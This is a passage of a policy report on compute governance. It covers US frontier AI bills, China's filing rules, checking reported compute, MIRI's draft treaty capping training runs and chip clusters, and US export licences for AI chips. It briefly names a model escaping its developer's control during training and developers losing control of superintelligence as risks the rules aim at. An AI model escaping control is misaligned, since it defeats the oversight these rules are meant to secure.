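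The other duties apply later in a model's life. Every covered developer would publish a report when it released a model. Large developers would commission yearly audits and submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The largest would also hire a licensed evaluator, which would report to the government at least every six months. A missing report could cost $1 million a day.

Unlike California, the federal government could intervene before a model's release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if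 the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order.

The bill would bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name all three state laws as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the bill descends, could also displace those laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the new bill restricts states more narrowly than the draft did.

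Another criticism of the bill, made in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is that the under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it as algorithms improved.

The bill was introduced on 23 July and went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Representative Trahan's revised text of November may have changed some of these details.

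The American AI Security Act would instead require a review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The duty would apply again after any substantial modification. The bill is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

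Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Anthropic argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Nobody has introduced the draft in Congress.

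Other bills differ mainly in what the government would receive. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, certain developers would submit reports to the commerce secretary. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and even model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a covered model without complying. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day.

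These bills have little time left, because they lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes incident reports and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Trump remains an obstacle, because he suggested in September that existing law was adequate and that he would not sign new rules for AI (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, more than Democrats will hold in either.

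### China's filing system

In China, a developer's duty to file with the government does not depend on the size of its training run. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must file before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses the security of its own service and submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing covers matters such as the sources of the training data and how the model responds to test questions, including politically sensitive ones. Officials may test the service themselves, and they can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend the service.

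In practice, China's filing requirement works as a licence to launch a service to the public. A popular chatbot needs a filing even if the model behind it is small. Because the rules exempt services that the Chinese public cannot use, a laboratory could train a model with 10^26 FLOP for its own research without filing.

### Notice without a power to stop

The EU can learn of a large run in advance but has no power to forbid it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, but developers would not have to tell the secretary when a run began. The Commerce Department would depend on a warning from an evaluator, an incident report or a summary of the risks from models already in internal use.

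Advance notice is useful even to an authority that can't stop a training run. An agency that expects a model in four months can recruit specialists and arrange secure access to it, which is hard to do within a 30-day review. It can also press the developer to change its plans, or use powers from other laws, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. The value of reporting depends largely on whether the agency that receives the reports, which in California is an emergency-services office, has the staff to act on them.

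A government that lacks staff and has no power beyond requiring notice can do little about a dangerous run except ask the developer to stop. A company that expects to beat its rivals by continuing has a strong reason to refuse. Powers over a model's release would also come too late to address a risk that arises during training, such as the model escaping its developer's control.

### Checking a reported figure

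An authority with access to billing records can check a developer's compute figure. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model it trained on 10,000 rented H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would take about 15 days. If the cloud company billed for two months, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to account for the rest.

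There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or work on other models. It is hard to determine which hours belong to which model, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs. Employees who know the true figure can help, and SB 53 protects some of those who report serious dangers. Without records or informants, only large misstatements are likely to be discovered, because outside estimates based on test scores are too rough to reveal small ones.

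The EU can demand the records and fine a developer for a false answer. The American laws are weaker because a developer that decides its model's training compute is just below 10^26 operations files nothing, and the state must suspect that a report is missing before it can check. The FRONTIER Act would penalise knowingly false statements in the report at release, but only on the subjects that the report must cover. Compute is not one of those subjects in the US House of Representatives' July text.

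### Cost and secrecy

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry critics of the Great American AI Act who objected to its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". The objection has some merit for audits, which require outside staff with access to a company's systems and employees, but much less for a notice of compute. A developer already tracks its chip-hours because it pays for them, and BIS estimated that the whole industry would spend 5,000 hours a year answering questions about security and testing as well as the size of runs.

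Secrecy is a more serious concern. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of model details and cyber-threat information could become a target for attackers. The FRONTIER Act would address part of this concern by letting developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they would have to send the under secretary the full version. The under secretary would have to restrict incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need for them. Those limits would not protect against a successful break-in, so it also matters how much a government collects. A rival could learn from a leaked notice when a company planned to train and on what scale. If the agency also held the model's weights, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow, a thief could take the model itself.

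## Proposed caps on training runs and clusters

No known law in force in early December 2026 caps the size of a training run or a cluster, so a developer that files the required notices and reports may train a model of any size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main rules that governments have based on training compute, and each requires reports, tests or disclosure. The bans it lists are only proposals.

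The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The paper sets out fifteen articles and explains the choices behind them. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task. The authors fear that developers would lose control of such a system, and they want to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to make it safe, which may take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement despite its drawbacks.

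They argue that a national cap would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that other states could join. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused.

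### The limits and the reasons for them

No member could conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. The authors set the cap slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, but they wanted a margin because they expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. MIRI describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts.

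The treaty would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many of these had published the weights, so nobody could stop people from using them. The treaty would allow that use and ban only large modifications.

Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to report all its training code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to consent in writing. The coalition's technical staff could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The proposal sets the lower figure at 10^22 because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the runs above it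 would also let the coalition track how fast algorithms were improving despite the treaty.

This middle band would be a heavy burden on small developers. At the price MIRI assumes, a run of 10^22 FLOP should cost about $10,000. A university laboratory with a grant of that size would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector before it could start the run.

The limit on clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, or 2% of the 12 million in the US remote access rule. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

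Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of around 16 chips, yet the draft says the limit might have to fall to 8.

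### How the cluster limit supports the run limit

A limit on the total computation in a training run is hard to enforce by itself, because outsiders cannot see how much computation a machine has done. Limiting cluster size as well helps, because it makes a banned run very slow outside monitored facilities. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 useful FLOP each second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 18 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes the five years calculated earlier.

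The paper assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which it calls realistic but optimistic, and calculates 7.3 days to pass the monitoring threshold and two years for a banned run. On either set of assumptions, somebody with an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years for a banned run, which would give inspectors years to discover it.

The same arithmetic determines which clusters the coalition should look for first. The table gives the paper's training times and its schedule for registering clusters of each size.

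| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips, registration would come about when the owner could first complete a banned run. The largest sites could finish such a run within hours, but satellites can detect them from their size, heat and power lines. This schedule is slower than the one in the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility.

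Each government would do most of the searching on its own territory. It could require owners to report their chips, compare those reports with manufacturers' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centres. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a declared site. If it could not monitor a factory, that factory would have to stop making AI chips.

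Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell permitted work from banned training. Under the draft, they could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations to check the operator's account. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

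### Who decides, and who is exempt

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the director-general could change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

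The paper says that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. But this requirement also makes the limits hard to tighten as algorithms improve, because a government that wanted looser limits would only have to veto each reduction.

The same rule weakens inspections. A member that suspected a secret cluster could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

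The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for them. Either Council member could veto an exemption. Military and intelligence data centres would not be exempt, although inspectors might have less physical access to them.

The treaty has no end date. The proposal suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and strong protections against misuse were in place.

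### Two other designs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier and much shorter treaty with the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. Each state would also have to write its own rules for models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Governments would report their large concentrations of AI hardware, although the draft doesn't specify a size. They would negotiate an enforcement agency later. The members would review the cap at least once a year. The agency could lift the cap if there were compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

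This treaty is stricter than MIRI's about existing models, because it bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Taken literally, it would forbid OpenAI from running GPT-4, and anyone who kept a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B would become a criminal or a treaty violator, depending on how each state wrote its law.

Under Belfield's proposal, national regulators could eventually approve or refuse individual training runs, but there would be no fixed cap. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards, monitor whether developers met them and help spread the benefits of AI. The import limits in his Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency. He argues that a state could not avoid the limits by stockpiling chips, because chips soon become outdated. The only suppliers that would have to take part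 are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Those a regulator refuses |
| Supervised runs | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | The largest, initially above 10^26 FLOP |
| Clusters | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Reports on large concentrations | Audits of the largest data centres |
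| China's role | Joint leader | Member like any other | Probably outside |

Belfield expects the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it still covers only a few developers. The cap in MIRI's draft would probably have to fall as algorithms improved. A rising threshold keeps the burden on industry small but lets models become steadily more capable. It therefore suits a government that wants to supervise the leading developers but doesn't help one that wants to halt them.

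Belfield's plan could also begin sooner, since it builds on existing regulators and export controls. He still expects it to take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on model rules for inspections.

### Models already above the cap

The largest existing models were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and Grok-3 used about 460 times that amount. Scher and colleagues note that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. Their proposed treaty is less strict in this respect, because companies could keep their best models in service but could not train better ones.

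That concession is safe only if the existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the authors thought that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. If a model could do a large part of AI research itself, a ban on training would not be enough, and inspectors would have to check what work models were doing in every large data centre. The authors warn that such checks would be more invasive and might be impossible. They use this to argue against waiting, but it also counts against their own draft, because developers have released considerably more capable models since 2025.

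### Better algorithms

Efficiency gains weaken the cluster limit as well as the cap. If efficiency triples each year, as is commonly estimated, one H100 could do the work of 16 of today's H100s after about two and a half years. The paper acknowledges that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

They would therefore restrict research too. The technical body would ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips, but would not restrict research on applications such as drug discovery. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models.

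This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. The paper concedes that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a new approach to AI, and even one discovery can make a large difference. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

A research ban would also raise constitutional questions in the United States. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech.

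### Training spread over many sites

The cluster limit is based on the assumption that a large run needs many chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two approaches that weaken this assumption: distributed training, which splits the work among several clusters, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own machines. New methods reduce how much data the machines must exchange, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Both approaches make a run harder to detect and shut down, and a decentralised run may have no single operator whom a regulator could order to stop.

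Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Training a model of that size would take 10^24 FLOP only if it used about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest conventional runs. If it continues to scale, governments could lose the ability to physically detect large training runs within a decade, according to the paper.

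A cap as low as MIRI's may be in danger sooner. Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP using sites that each stayed within the 16-chip limit. The simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so it is weaker evidence than an actual run of that size would be.

MIRI's draft treaty counts chips that work together on one task as a single cluster wherever they are, and it restricts distributed-training research that would help people avoid monitoring. A developer who split a banned run across sites would therefore be breaking the treaty, but inspectors would still have to find the sites and show that they were connected.

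To make that easier, Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining companies' finances and encouraging whistleblowers. Kryś and colleagues add that export controls remain relevant. Spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a government that controls the chip supply can still limit the run.

Decentralised training may also have benefits. Kryś and colleagues suggest it could let people train models on private data without giving the data away, and could prevent a few companies from holding all the power over AI. A ban on research into these methods would give up some of these benefits.

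### Leaving the agreement

A government might also break the treaty openly, which arms-control specialists call breakout. The danger is that the other members might not be able to stop it in time. MIRI's draft leaves the world's AI chips in working order, so breakout could be fast. Under MIRI's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in twelve days. If governments had instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

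Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and because they think monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough. Concentrating chips in declared facilities would help, since other states would know what to disable. The Council could limit yearly chip production, and all sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need its unanimous consent.

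MIRI's draft would allow a state to withdraw with 12 months' notice, and Miotti and Wasil's treaty with six. During the 12 months, MIRI's draft would require the state to give up its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government leaving in order to race in AI would have little reason to comply.

If a country exceeded the treaty's limits, other states could act against it, starting with sanctions and going as far as cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Strikes might deter a small state, but the threat is least credible against the United States and China, the two countries most able to exceed the limits, because both have nuclear weapons and bombing either's data centres could start a nuclear war.

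The paper mentions stronger safeguards that its draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. These measures would make breakout much harder, but each country would have to let a rival shut down machines its economy depended on.

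### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In 2024, Belfield doubted that China would join even his less restrictive agency, citing general hostility between China and the US, China's objections to US chip controls, and American fears of espionage. MIRI's draft would require much more trust, because Chinese inspectors would have access to American developers' code and data.

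Public support may be less of an obstacle. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories did not endorse a particular FLOP limit or the inspections needed to enforce one.

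Whether a cap is justified depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without one. In a 2023 survey cited in the proposal, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Most gave a lower figure, and someone who thinks the risk is very small has little reason to give up decades of better AI.

Others accept that the risk is real but think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The paper replies that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and that people could not be sure they could trust systems that seemed able to solve it. Critics also worry that the monitoring would give governments authoritarian powers. The paper acknowledges this danger but argues that the present course is worse, since it could leave as few as one to ten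 people in control of superintelligence.

Under the proposal, the United States and China would reach the treaty in stages. They would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI development and begin sharing information. They would then notify each other before training runs above an agreed size, and only later negotiate a cap. Even the notification stage would require new American rules to replace the revoked reporting duty.

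## Export licences for advanced chips

The United States can influence where developers carry out large training runs without a treaty, because it already controls who may buy most of the chips. Under a 2018 law, the Bureau of Industry and Security can change its chip rules without a vote in Congress or a public comment period, and it has changed them repeatedly since 2022.

### One shipment through the system

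Suppose a company in California sells 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, to a data centre in Malaysia. The exporter must first classify the servers under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list controlled items by export control classification number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so these servers fall under 4A090.

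Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its TPP and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains that paragraph .a covers the most powerful data-centre chips. Paragraph .b covers weaker ones that can still train large AI systems. A data-centre chip belongs in paragraph .a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it also has a TPP of 15,832. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

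Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination. Until November 2026, these goods needed a licence for about 40 countries, including China, Russia, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The remote access rule added five countries, including Malaysia. Germany and Japan are not on the list.

The exporter must also find out who owns the buyer. A sale anywhere in the world needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia. A sale to a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent therefore needs a licence, because Tencent is headquartered in China. BIS wrote in November that this requirement had always applied when such a company was the real purchaser, even if someone else took delivery, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In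 The Cloud* (2026).

Other parts of the EAR restrict sales for military or weapons uses and sales to organisations that BIS has blacklisted on its Entity List. A control now also covers data centres that rent computing power to companies from restricted countries. The 800 chips in this shipment have an aggregate TPP of 12.7 million, so renting all of them to a Chinese company would slightly exceed that control's threshold of 12 million.

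Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes two exceptions that allow exporters to sell some chips not used in data centres without a licence. An exporter using one of them to ship to a restricted country must notify BIS and wait 25 days, while sales to the other listed countries need no notice. Neither exception covers the H200, which is a data-centre chip.

The exporter in this example therefore has to apply for a licence. BIS presumes approval or denial for some applications, though the facts can in principle overcome that presumption. It decides applications for exports to Malaysia case by case, with no presumption. It considers US security and foreign policy, how effective Malaysia's export controls are, and how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

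Small changes to the shipment can change the result. The table assumes that no data centre involved rents computing power above the new threshold to companies from restricted countries.

| Shipment | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| H200s to a German company in Germany | No | – |
| H200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Presumption of denial |
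| H200s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| H200s to a US company's data centre in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report monthly | – |
| H200s from the United States to a company in China | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets set conditions |
| H200s from Taiwan directly to a company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| B200s to a company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

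### How the rules grew

Before October 2022, US chip controls mainly restricted sales to particular buyers, such as suppliers to the Chinese military. Civilian companies could buy the same chips freely and share them, or what they computed with them, with restricted buyers. The rule of 7 October 2022 closed this gap by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in China.

That rule covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 chips but had slower connections, so Chinese companies could buy them without a licence.

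In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added performance density because, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains, it feared that customers would buy many small chips that together matched a restricted one. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 3,960 and fall below a limit of 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the area, so the density would stay at about 19 and the small chips would still need a licence.

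The 2023 rule also dealt with purchases made outside China. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had seen Chinese organisations obtain restricted goods through third countries. BIS introduced the test based on a buyer's headquarters and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries in total, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In countries not under an arms embargo, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer had a parent company in a restricted country, so the licence there mainly let BIS see who was buying.

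Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9. Paragraph .b begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 fell just outside the controls. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal when running finished models, and it doesn't count towards TPP or density.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

At the start of 2025, a company could still build a very large cluster in a country to which chips could be exported without a licence, such as Malaysia, and then rent it to Chinese customers or pass the chips on. That January, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers.

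Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips with few restrictions. Licence applications for exports to the restricted countries faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country had a quota of 790 million TPP for the years up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met BIS's security requirements could apply to build data centres beyond the quota. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these purchases didn't count towards the quota.

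The quotas would have limited how much computing power could be imported by countries such as India and Switzerland, with which the United States had no dispute. Industry and several US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, during which exporters were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied, because that rule had also written some earlier BIS guidance into law.

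### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 chip to China. In July it agreed to let them resume, and the two companies then agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that by late August the government had still not published a regulation to put the payment into law.

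The payment was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress might examine whether the government had the authority to take the money. It also reports that some former officials were concerned that the administration was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

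In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip while withholding the newest could slow its push to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The decision responded to the fear that export controls were helping Chinese chipmakers, whereas the rules of October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025 were meant to close gaps in the controls.

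BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). For exports to buyers in China or Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a company can't design a new chip to fit the limits.

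To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- US customers will not wait longer for their own chips because of the sale, and factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will total no more than half of what US customers have received since its launch.
- No military or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
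- The buyer checks its customers and protects the site, and will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

If US customers had received a million H200s since launch, for example, up to 500,000 could go to China. The limit for an older chip stops rising once US customers stop buying it.

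Only exports from the United States qualify for this review. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, so it avoids the constitutional problem with the payment on the H20. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre outside the restricted countries, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Frankfurt.

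### Five more countries, and the UAE

The remote access rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence with one for particular countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may reach users who could not have obtained a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

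A sale in the five countries needs no licence if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, the exporter must report each month the parties to the sale, their owners, and the chips' destination, model, number and TPP. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for BIS to decide, while Amazon can install the same chips nearby after its supplier files a form. The exclusion reduces the burden on American firms and gives them an advantage over local rivals. It relies on American owners to notice and prevent diversion.

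Law firms disagree about whether the rule changes anything for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight list it alongside the five countries as subject to a new licence requirement, with an exception for sales that involve only preapproved organisations. According to Legal 500's article, the rule preserves favourable treatment the UAE received in July 2026, when BIS amended its country groups. The article describes most sales as needing a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve, while approved organisations on a published list need none. Morrison Foerster's overview and BIS's summary name only the five countries.

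In both detailed accounts, an exporter must get a licence unless everyone receiving or using the chips is on the approved list. The accounts differ only on whether this requirement is new. The UAE was already among the 43 countries in 2023. A likely explanation is that the July amendments moved the UAE out of the groups that trigger the older requirement, so BIS had to write a separate one.

The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise it. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

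### What companies actually sold

Few H20s seem to have reached China after the reversal in July 2025. The Chinese government discouraged purchases on security grounds, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making the chip. Nvidia sold $650 million worth of H20s outside China instead.

More is known about the H200 because the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records in November 2026. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested.

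Tencent's licences covered 150,000 chips. If Tencent could connect them all, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days, under the earlier assumptions about precision and utilisation. That is nearly 200 times the computing power a Chinese company can now rent abroad before the data-centre control applies.

More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had reviewed the security risks seriously, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The criticism is strongest for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were briefly on the list in February 2026 but were formally restored to it only in June, after the department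 had approved their licences.

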